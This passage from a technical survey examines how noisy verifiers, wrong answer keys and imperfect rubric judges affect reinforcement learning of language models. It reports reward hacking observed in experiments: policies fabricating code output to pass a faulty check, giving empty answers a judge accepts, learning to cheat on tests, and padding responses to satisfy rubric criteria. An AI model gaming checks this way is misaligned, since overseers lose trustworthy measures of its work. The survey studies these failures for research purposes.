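| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 24.9 |

Across all their settings, the losses range from 0.2 points, for Llama-3.2-3B in the last column, to 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at a J of only 0.1. Lv and colleagues attribute noise tolerance to strong reasoning ability, which they find in Qwen models but not in Llama models. These results don't fit that pattern, since the model that lost least at J = 0.3 is a Llama and the one that lost most is the largest Qwen.

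*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tests whether more computation can make up for noise. The study trained two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) with GRPO on GSM8K, adding false positives and false negatives to the rewards at controlled rates and increasing the number of answers sampled per question. Models trained on noisy rewards remained less accurate than those trained on clean rewards, and each increase in sampling brought a much smaller gain than the last.

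False negatives also did more damage than false positives, the reverse of what Rad and colleagues found. The effect of σ could explain this if the models already solved most of the training problems, because false negatives slow training more in that case.

### What reconciles the results

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. "Rate, not fate" describes where training ends up if it continues indefinitely without a penalty. The experiments measure accuracy after a fixed number of updates, when a policy that learns more slowly will still be behind. El Mansouri and colleagues also used a KL penalty, which lowers the end point. Gupta and Joshi point out that the set-up also lacked *clipping*, which limits how far one update can change an output's probability. Restoring it in a short test raised the noisy run's accuracy by about six points. Some of the reported losses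 therefore reflect the training recipe as well as the noise.

Sampling more answers per question also differs from training for longer. In the two-outcome model, the average movement per update depends only weakly on group size, unless passes or failures are very rare. Larger groups mainly make each update less random. A fair test of "rate, not fate" would hold group size fixed and continue the noisy runs for several times as many updates, but the compute-supervision study varied group size instead.

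The equation for b describes only the average update, so it leaves out the effect of randomness. Noise multiplies the useful part of each update by J but doesn't reduce the random variation in proportion. Averaging out that variation to the same degree therefore takes roughly 1/J² times as many samples, or 25 times as many at J = 0.2. With too few samples, a run can drift by chance into a region where the policy almost never succeeds and where, according to the same equation, learning nearly stops. This may have happened to Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy was already low, though no experiment has tested this explanation.

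The models also differ in how much they had to learn from correct verdicts. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with a reward that ignored the answer and counted 40 stock reasoning phrases, such as "first I need to". Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the policy's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before answering. Most of the rise from 5% to 75.85% therefore didn't require knowing which answers were right. On that reading, correct verdicts were worth only the last 5.6 points, and the run with 40% flips obtained 1.8 of them. That is a third of the benefit, a much less impressive result than 72 against 76 suggests. (All of these are peak scores, which flatter runs that fluctuate.)

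### Gains from purely random rewards

A reward that ignores the output has a J of zero, so its covariance with quality is zero and a model should learn nothing from it. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards and raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse when trained on random rewards, and that the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

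These results don't contradict the covariance condition, which describes the average effect of the reward in an idealized update. They do mean that something other than the reward's information raised the score. Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- **Clipping.** Random rewards push each output up as often as down, but clipping doesn't cut the two kinds of push equally, so they no longer cancel. Shao and colleagues argue that the remainder strengthens what the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that is reasoning in the form of code, which happens to work well on these problems.
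- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of such overlap, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **Model strength.** Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026), calculate that the clipping effect is too small to carry a learning signal. They also find gains in models outside the Qwen family, and attribute them to how capable the model already is.

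*Mirage or Method?* (2025) gives some support to the third explanation. Uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model, but only on two kinds of task, Operation and Counterfactual. If contamination of MATH-500 fully explained the gains, Llama should not have improved on those tasks. The paper also reports that correct rewards made Qwen2.5-7B write code less often on mathematics problems, while random rewards barely changed how often it did. This is hard to reconcile with a general shift in coding behavior, although Shao and colleagues' argument concerns the mathematics-tuned model.

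The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and more than one explanation could be right. Noise tolerance is hard to measure because a gain under noisy rewards may have nothing to do with the verdicts. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 policy-training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model, and they recommend including a run with random rewards for comparison. Two of the experiments above include such a run. With random rewards, Rad and colleagues' policy gained 0.6 points (J = 0), compared with 8.0 for clean rewards, and Lv and colleagues' training failed (50% flips). In both cases, the much larger gains at positive J must have come from the information left in the reward.

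## Errors that depend on the output

In the experiments with random flips, the error rates stayed at the values the researchers had set. Real errors usually depend on some property of the output, such as its format, a phrase it contains or how close its answer is to the right one. The false positive rate is then an average over bad outputs with and without the property, and training can change the rate by changing the proportion of each.

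Suppose a check accepts everything written in a certain style and makes no other mistakes. At first, a tenth of outputs use the style. Only 2% of those are good, compared with 22% of the rest, so 20% of all outputs are good. The check accepts every good output and 12% of bad ones, which gives it a J of 0.88, well above the 0.7 of the running example. The result of a long training run still depends on where the errors fall and how the policy changes:

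| | FPR at the start | FPR at the end | Good outputs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors at the same rate | 0.12 | 0.12 | 100% |
| Errors tied to the style; each output's probability changes separately | 0.12 | 1.00 | 67% |
| Errors tied to the style; the policy changes its style but not its skill | 0.12 | 1.00 | 2% |

If each output's probability changes separately, as the covariance formula assumes, good outputs become more common at the same rate as bad outputs in the style, because both always pass. Their ratio stays at 200 to 98 while the other bad outputs disappear. After that, every output passes and accuracy stays at 67%, the check's PPV before training.

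A neural network can't adjust its outputs one at a time, though. An update that favours one output in the style makes the whole style more common, and a style is usually easier to learn than a skill. If the policy adopts the style before its answers improve, accuracy falls to 2%. The covariance condition doesn't account for this. No good output fails this check, so J can't be negative, and the condition therefore implies that no step could reduce accuracy.

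### Differential misclassification

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare groups of people. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* (Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold, 2020) defines misclassification of an outcome as *nondifferential* if its TPR and FPR are the same for treated and untreated people who are otherwise alike, and *differential* if those rates vary with treatment.

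A drug trial that sorts patients into responders and non-responders has nondifferential error if its error rates are the same for treated and untreated patients. Suppose 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones truly respond. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, the trial records response rates of 62% and 48%. The true difference of 20 points shrinks to 14, which is J times 20. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* finds this kind of underestimate in two case studies. Penning de Vries and colleagues warn that nondifferential error is guaranteed to shrink an effect only under further conditions.

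*Assessing Dietary Outcomes in Intervention Studies* (Kirkpatrick, Collins and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of differential error from the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study. Researchers checked women's reported energy intake against a biochemical measurement and found that those who had attended nutrition sessions underreported it by about 5% more than the comparison group. The sessions had changed how the women described their diets, so comparing the two groups' reports would misstate the sessions' effect on intake.

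Training a policy against a check is an intervention of this kind, and the two groups are the outputs before and after training. If accuracy stays at 20% and the TPR at 0.9 while the FPR rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the pass rate climbs from 34% to 58% without any real improvement. Evaluators can't detect this using only an error rate measured before training. In *Characterizing Measurement Error in Dietary Sodium in Longitudinal Intervention Studies*, Pittman, Stuart and Siddique (2020) found that the relation between reported and measured salt intake can differ by time and treatment group, and they advise researchers to keep measuring that relation in both groups throughout a trial.

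Error rates can also change even when nothing rewards triggering errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge with no answer key whose FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model writing the answers became stronger. Its false negative rate depended on problem difficulty and was 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. *Variation in Verification* likewise found that harder problems lowered the TPR but had no consistent effect on the FPR.

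### An arithmetic task with planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when a policy can learn to trigger or avoid a check's errors. Their models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can grade such sums exactly, so the researchers could add errors to the verdicts and still measure true accuracy at every step. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO for 500 steps, sampling four answers to each of 64 new questions per step.

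The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 500 further questions:

| What the faulty check did | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Made no errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepted 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejected 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
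| Rejected correct answers that lacked the mark | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepted any answer containing a certain polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepted any answer naming a certain programming language | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives delayed learning. The policy first stopped using the format that the check rejected, and then improved much as it would have with a perfect check. This happened even when the check rejected every correct answer in English, so its false negative rate began near 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write text that the language detector did not recognize as English. A check with only false negatives never rewards wrong answers, but the policy still needs some way to avoid the error. If a check rejected every answer in a subject, the policy would learn nothing in that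 subject.

The errors may have done more than delay some OLMo runs, which ended 9 to 14 points below the clean one. More steps might have closed those gaps, but the experiment stopped at 500.

False positives for nearly correct answers caused training to stall. The FPR rose almost to 1 within about 50 steps, so nearly every answer passed and most groups had equal scores. Accuracy did not fall back, because aiming close to the right answer is compatible with getting it exactly right.

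The two words had very different effects because the models also learned the kind of answer that came with each one. The polite opening usually came before ordinary, correct working. The name of the programming language came with a habit of writing code and then making up its output. In one example, the model "calculated" −33.05 when the true answer was 79.637. The check rewarded this habit every time, and the policy lost its ability to do sums the ordinary way.

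The plateau reduced the Qwen model's reliability more than its ability. With sixteen attempts per question, the model trained on the polite word solved 90.0% of questions, compared with 91.0% after clean training. The model trained on the programming-language word solved 4.0%. Single-attempt accuracy also depends partly on how randomly a model samples its answers. Without any training, less random sampling raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%, so a plateau at 64.3% may represent only a modest gain in arithmetic skill.

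Egashira and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The overall pattern of delay, plateau and collapse held.

### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

To predict which errors lead to collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a pattern. They compute each output's advantage as GRPO would, but from the true verdicts, and average it over the outputs that contain the pattern. If S is the set of those outputs and A*(y) is the true advantage of output y,

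C = (1/|S|) × Σ A*(y), summed over the outputs in S.

Suppose two of eight answers to a question are correct. The correct ones have a true advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If three answers contain the pattern and one of them is correct, C is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58)/3 = 0.19. A positive C means answers with the pattern are better than average.

The researchers then chose 51 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. For each phrase, they trained OLMo with a check that accepted any answer containing it. Four of the runs show the main outcomes:

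| Phrase | C | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes adding to a running total | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| Says which numbers to add first | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| Announces a check of the answer | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| Repeats part of the instructions | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive C led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with correct working. Phrases with a negative C led to collapse if they were common at the start. For example, the policy that learned to repeat its instructions stopped giving answers. Rare phrases with a negative C faded and did little harm.

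The phrase's initial frequency probably matters because the policy is learning the phrase and the arithmetic at the same time. The phrase guarantees a pass, which is a large advantage while most other answers fail. If the phrase starts out rare, the policy may learn the arithmetic before the phrase spreads, and by then using it adds little reward.

The effect also depends on how reliably the error occurs. When the check accepted only 80% of the wrong answers that named the programming language, training was slow but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the error, probably because the check still distinguished right from wrong among answers with the pattern. Its J for those answers is 0 if it accepts all of them, but 0.5 if it rejects half of the wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result to a low conditional advantage, C, but C depends only on the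 true verdicts, so it is the same however often the error occurs.

A check with a lower error rate can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues took the check that accepted nearly correct answers and halved its range, so that it allowed errors on only one side of the true value. The new check accepts strictly fewer wrong answers, yet training with it produced worse models, especially with OLMo. Suppose the true answer is 100 and the policy's answers usually miss by a few units in either direction. If the check accepts anything from 90 to 110, the policy passes most often by centering its answers on 100. If the check accepts only 100 to 110, the policy does best by centering them on about 105, so it learns to overestimate.

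The same error can affect models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the name of the programming language, so that error did not affect its training. But its accuracy collapsed when the check accepted nearly correct answers, at every tolerance except the strictest tested (0.01%), while the same error had only stalled the other two models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could already produce nearly correct answers at the start, so the tolerant check added little reward for improving.

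Some systematic errors are hard to trigger. When the check accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3 and the errors only delayed learning.

### Leaky unit tests

Zhang studied errors that were already present in a real benchmark. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks with two different rewards, running each version five times. One version rewarded programs that passed the few original tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed a much larger extended suite. Everything else was the same. Zhang used the extended suites to grade both versions on 292 other tasks, and had preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and criteria in advance.

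The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but accuracy on the other tasks was only 0.20 points lower (90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher). The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests stayed at about 15%, so the policy was not learning to produce more of them. Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and found no growth in this share, although the test on the Llama model would probably have missed a rise of four points.

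These false positives had no common trigger. Each task's tests had their own gaps, so a wrong program that passed one task's tests would not help on another task. On the task with the most persistent errors, the audit confirmed 55 programs as wrong, and no two were the same. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong results. When correct and incorrect programs in a group both passed, they received the same advantage, as in the earlier case where each output's probability changes separately. But in about 12% of groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the extended tests, so all the positive signal went to programs that were probably wrong.

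Zhang was able to predict which tasks would produce many false positives by running a small audit before training. He drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. During training, false positives made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on the 77 tasks the audit had flagged and 2.1% on the rest.

The study is weaker evidence that leaky tests are harmless than it appears. Training improved accuracy on the other tasks by only about two points, so a loss of 0.74 points would be more than a third of the gain. The audit described earlier found that about half of the supposed false positives were not real errors by the policy, so the two rewards also differed less in quality than the 8.37 points suggest. The study also used only small models and short programs.

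### Wrong keys that match the model's own mistakes

A wrong answer key can do more damage than a test that accepts some wrong answers, because it also makes the check reject correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose keys were wrong answers that the same model had given. They started from the dataset behind an earlier claim that models learn well from entirely wrong keys. At least 16% of those keys were correct, for instance because a problem had several valid answers. Removing the problems with correct keys left 12,769.

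Training on these keys lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 9.0 points compared with training on correct keys, to about the same level as rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. Yet the model received about 2.5 times as much reward during training as it did with correct keys, because the wrong keys matched answers it already tended to give. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". With several attempts per problem, the trained model's solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's.

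On a problem with a wrong key, the TPR is 0 and the FPR is above 0, so J is negative. The two-outcome model of GRPO therefore predicts a collapse on every training problem. Accuracy on new problems held up better, probably because a wrong answer to one problem rarely fits another. Random-integer keys did more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. The model rarely matched these keys, so J was close to zero and the theory predicts no learning in either direction. The cause of the decline is unclear.

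Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 9.8 points when all the keys were wrong and by 1.5 points when only 10% were. Human mistakes had similar effects. Zhu and Kang examined 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions to translate into database queries, and found that 372 needed correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected examples than when trained on the originals.

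### Structure and rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger lower accuracy gradually or do little damage. Within each category, the error rate affects the amount of damage. This explains why some studies found an imperfect check good enough while Zhu and Kang found noisy data destructive.

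Unplanted errors have also caused collapse. In one surveyed study, policies trained against a real language-model judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems, mostly by giving empty answers that the judge accepted.

The survey's third category is too broad. It includes both the leaky tests and the wrong keys, even though the model in Zhu and Kang's experiment received plenty of reward for its mistakes. The leaky tests still rewarded correct programs, whereas the wrong keys rejected correct answers, and that difference probably explains more of the results than whether the policy could trigger the error. The second category is hard to apply in practice. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it, and a developer may find that out only by training the policy.

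The evidence is also narrow. It relies heavily on Qwen models, and Gupta and Joshi note that most tasks were mathematical and that several central results rest on a single run. Models from other families may respond differently. In one study, six models first learned from examples, 1.2% of which involved cheating on the tests. Two of them, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, did so rarely or never.

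Conditional advantage and initial frequency are the most specific predictors available, but they come from one arithmetic task where the researchers knew the error pattern because they had created it. A developer using a real judge would first have to find the pattern.

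## Training against rubrics with imperfect criteria

Real judges enter training mostly through rubrics, which developers use for medical advice, writing and other tasks without a checkable answer. The reward is again the share of the rubric's total weight that a response earns. With m criteria, weights wₖ and verdicts vₖ (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), this is

R = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ).

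Avoiding a fault counts as a pass, with wₖ positive.

A rubric-based reward can be wrong because the judge gives a wrong verdict on a criterion, or because the rubric omits something that matters or gives it too little weight. A better judge gives fewer wrong verdicts but doesn't fix the rubric's omissions or weights.

### How criteria compensate for one another

Suppose a user describes a sudden, severe headache. The rubric gives 4 points for telling the user to go to hospital at once. It gives 1 point each for six lesser items, such as listing warning signs, advising rest and using clear headings. Response A is short, tells the user to go to hospital at once and lists the warning signs. Response B covers all six lesser items but says only that some people with headaches end up in hospital.

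| Judge | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Random errors (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.2), on average | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Passes any mention of a hospital, otherwise perfect | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Response B scores higher even with a perfect judge, because its six easy points compensate for the four it misses. Random errors multiply the gap by J, shrinking it from 0.10 to 0.07, but B still leads. The systematic error widens the gap to 0.50. A perfect judge would bring it back to 0.10, and training would still favour B. If B also recommended a dangerous dose of painkillers, no score in the table would change, because no criterion covers it.

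*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains why a policy would drift towards answers like B. When the reward is a weighted sum, raising the chance of meeting a criterion by one percentage point adds the same reward per unit of weight, however hard the criterion is. A language model can add advice about rest to any answer, but recognizing an emergency takes medical reasoning.

The paper tested this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100 on average. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. Part of the 7.3-point gain may come from wrong verdicts on criteria that asked for more than a mention.

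### Wrong verdicts under a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses on the same rubrics. The table compares three candidate judges with the panel's majority on the untrained policy's responses. The figures are percentages of all verdicts:

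| Judge | Medical, wrongly passed | Medical, wrongly failed | Science, wrongly passed | Science, wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

The panel gave the untrained policy about 25% of the medical points and 30% of the science points. If the policy met similar shares of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate was roughly 14% in medicine and 28% in science.

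To track errors during training, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had begun to pass in the last 25 updates. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The medical result for GPT-4o-mini was similar for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

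Newly passed criteria are often borderline, so many of these passes would be wrong even without exploitation. The evidence for exploitation is the rise in wrong passes. The panel is also fallible. On a scale where 100 means full agreement with medical and science experts, its members scored 79 to 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. Some of GPT-OSS-120B's "wrong" passes may therefore have been right. Judges only four to six points apart on a fixed set can still lead to very different training runs.

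The wrong passes fell into three groups. In 36%, the judge passed a response that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it credited a claim or explanation that the response never stated. In the other 29%, it matched the response to the criterion too loosely, for instance by accepting the right topic in place of a specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

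Even with the weak judge, the policy improved when the panel graded it against the rubric. Its medical score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 after 250 updates and then fell to 0.36. Stopping at the peak would have been better, but GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising, so they didn't show when to stop.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it is to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 updates of the panel's peak. The signal rests on the assumption that following the rubric is the goal, so it cannot reveal anything the rubric omits.

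Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar peak and decline. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 updates, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger "gold" judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 health prompts with rubrics written by physicians. The *proxy–gold gap* is the difference between the two judges' scores. The *overclaim fraction* is the share of criteria that the training judge passes and the gold judge rejects.

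The gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 updates and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. Criteria that GPT-4o-mini rejected but the gold judge passed never exceeded 3.1% of all criteria. By the end of training on science rubrics, every response reached the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

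Their remedy removes a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each update, using the same subset for all responses to a prompt so that the scores stay comparable. The table gives averages between updates 400 and 600, in percent:

| | Gold score, medical | Overclaim, medical | Gold score, science | Overclaim, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 28.2 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About half dropped | 30.1 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

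Dropout leaves the relative influence of the criteria unchanged on average. It adds noise, mostly to the advantages of responses that lead because of a single criterion, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts. The highest gold score during training changed less, from 31.2% to 31.5% in medicine and from 67.5% to 69.8% in science. Most of the benefit is therefore a slower decline after the peak, and a developer who could stop at the peak would gain little. Each condition had only one run.

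In these experiments, nobody knew the judge's biases in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) builds a test environment that adds known biases to a rubric judge, so that researchers can identify when a policy starts to exploit them.

### What the rubric leaves out

The proxy–gold gap measures only wrong verdicts, because both judges apply the same criteria. To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues also had the panel compare responses without seeing the rubric. They used the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, where wrong verdicts were fairly rare. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained policy's response on 78.4%. The same models rated the responses from 1 to 7:

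| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to content a response should include and only 8.6% to being correct or avoiding faults. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Responses nearly tripled in length during training and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and the study did not test whether rebalancing the rubric would prevent the decline.

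A more accurate training judge reduced the drop in the overall rating but did not prevent it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B.

Over the same medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.32. HealthBench is a set of rubrics too, and 76% of its weight also rewards including things, so a higher score can't rule out an omission that it shares with the training rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects before training by correcting the rubric instead of the judge.

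### Grouping criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that adding up the criteria is itself part of the problem. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its *coverage*, which is its score on HealthBench's criteria for each prompt. It also measured *appropriateness*, the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that training did not use, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria.

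The researchers then changed the reward. The scores below are averages over three training runs, apart from the untrained model:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
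| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion on directness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Rewritten groups plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

The grouped versions sort each prompt's criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where to send the patient. A group's weight counts toward the score only if the response meets every criterion in the group.

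This changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a group has three criteria of equal weight, which the policy meets independently with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. If the criteria were summed, an extra percentage point on any of them would add the same expected reward. In the group, an extra point on the hard criterion adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 percent of the group's weight, while one on an easy criterion adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 percent, so the incentive to improve on the hard criterion is nine times as strong.

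But responses may fail a large group of criteria so often that the policy has nothing to learn from. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single rewritten group, every response got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets GRPO sampled.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in training. Halving the length limit recovered only 1.1 points, so long answers alone don't explain the loss. A single overall score worked at least as well as grouping, which suggests that grouping's all-or-nothing rule is not essential. In the successful versions, no criterion earns points separately.

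Omissions from the rubrics mattered about as much as the weighted sum did. The added criterion required the response to answer the question directly, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It recovered 8.2 points on its own under the plain weighted sum, and 17.1 when combined with the rewritten groups. The paper does not count the criterion as part of its method because it is nearly the same as what the appropriateness test measures. That is a fair reason not to claim the gain, but the gain still supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics leave out important requirements.

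No version in the table reached the untrained model's 54.1. Points still add up across groups, so adding material still earns points. The policy trained with rewritten groups wrote about three times as much as the untrained model.

Wrong verdicts may also have contributed. On 27.5% of the physician criteria, a judge from the training judge's family passed the untrained model's answer while the stricter evaluation judge failed it. After training with the weighted sum, this share rose to about 45%. Grouping also changes what the judge is asked, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the weighted sum from the effect of the judge's errors.

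A developer therefore faces a trade-off in how finely to divide a rubric. Judges often pass a compound criterion when the response meets only part of it. Splitting the criterion makes each verdict easier, but then each part earns points separately. Grouping the parts ties their points together again, but it also brings back compound verdicts. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this difference to how much long lists of substantive requirements demand of the judge.

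### Criteria that judges grade unequally well

A criterion's influence on the reward depends on its *reward gain* as well as its weight, wₖ. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines reward gain as the judge's average score for responses that meet the criterion minus its average score for those that don't. For pass/fail verdicts, this is Youden's J, so the criterion's effective weight is wₖ × Jₖ.

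In the headache example, suppose J is 0.3 for the hospital criterion and 0.9 for the other six. The hospital criterion's 4 points then act like 1.2 and the other 6 points like 5.4, so the hospital criterion's share of the total influence falls from 40% to 18%. With Mistral-7B as the judge, Fan and colleagues found an average J of 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37, although some of that spread probably comes from estimating J on small sets of responses.

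Giving every criterion the same gain can make the reward rank responses less accurately. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale Mistral-7B's confidence scores this way, the share of response sets that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also amplifies a criterion's noise, by a factor of ten if the gain is 0.1.

Limiting extreme confidence scores worked better, raising the share to 77.2%. Training Mistral-7B on writing prompts raised its score on WritingBench, a writing test, from 43.3 to 52.2 with the limited scores, but only to 45.8 with the original ones. The ranking test defines the better response as the one that meets more criteria, so it treats the rubric as correct.

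Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, estimate without true labels how informative each criterion is. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each question a difficulty and a *discrimination*, which is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. They treat the criteria as questions and a response's quality as ability. The reward is the level of quality that best explains the response's whole pattern of verdicts.

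To test this against noise, they corrupted verdicts at a level of 0.20 and measured how closely the resulting advantages matched those from clean verdicts, where 100 is a perfect match. They compared the method with the plain share of criteria passed:

| Where the errors fell | More accurate reward | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| On some of the criteria (four patterns) | Item response model | 1.3 to 5.1 |
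| Evenly on all criteria, or in favour of certain lengths | Share of criteria passed | 0.8 to 1.2 |

Verdicts on an unusually noisy criterion agree less with the rest, so the model can give them less weight. If all the criteria are equally noisy, none stands out. A length-related bias can shift many verdicts together, and the model may attribute the shared shift to quality, as CARE could in the earlier work on panels of judges.

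These figures describe advantages computed from fixed verdicts, not the performance of trained policies. In training, Qwen3.5-4B satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria with the method than with the weighted sum, averaged over four datasets with one run each. Repeated verdicts differed from the consensus only 1.27% of the time, so the judge would probably repeat most of its remaining errors if it graded the same responses again.

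The method also assumes that every criterion reflects one underlying quality. If the hospital advice in the headache example were unrelated to the other six items, the model could treat it as uninformative even though it matters most.

### Evidence that decomposition helps

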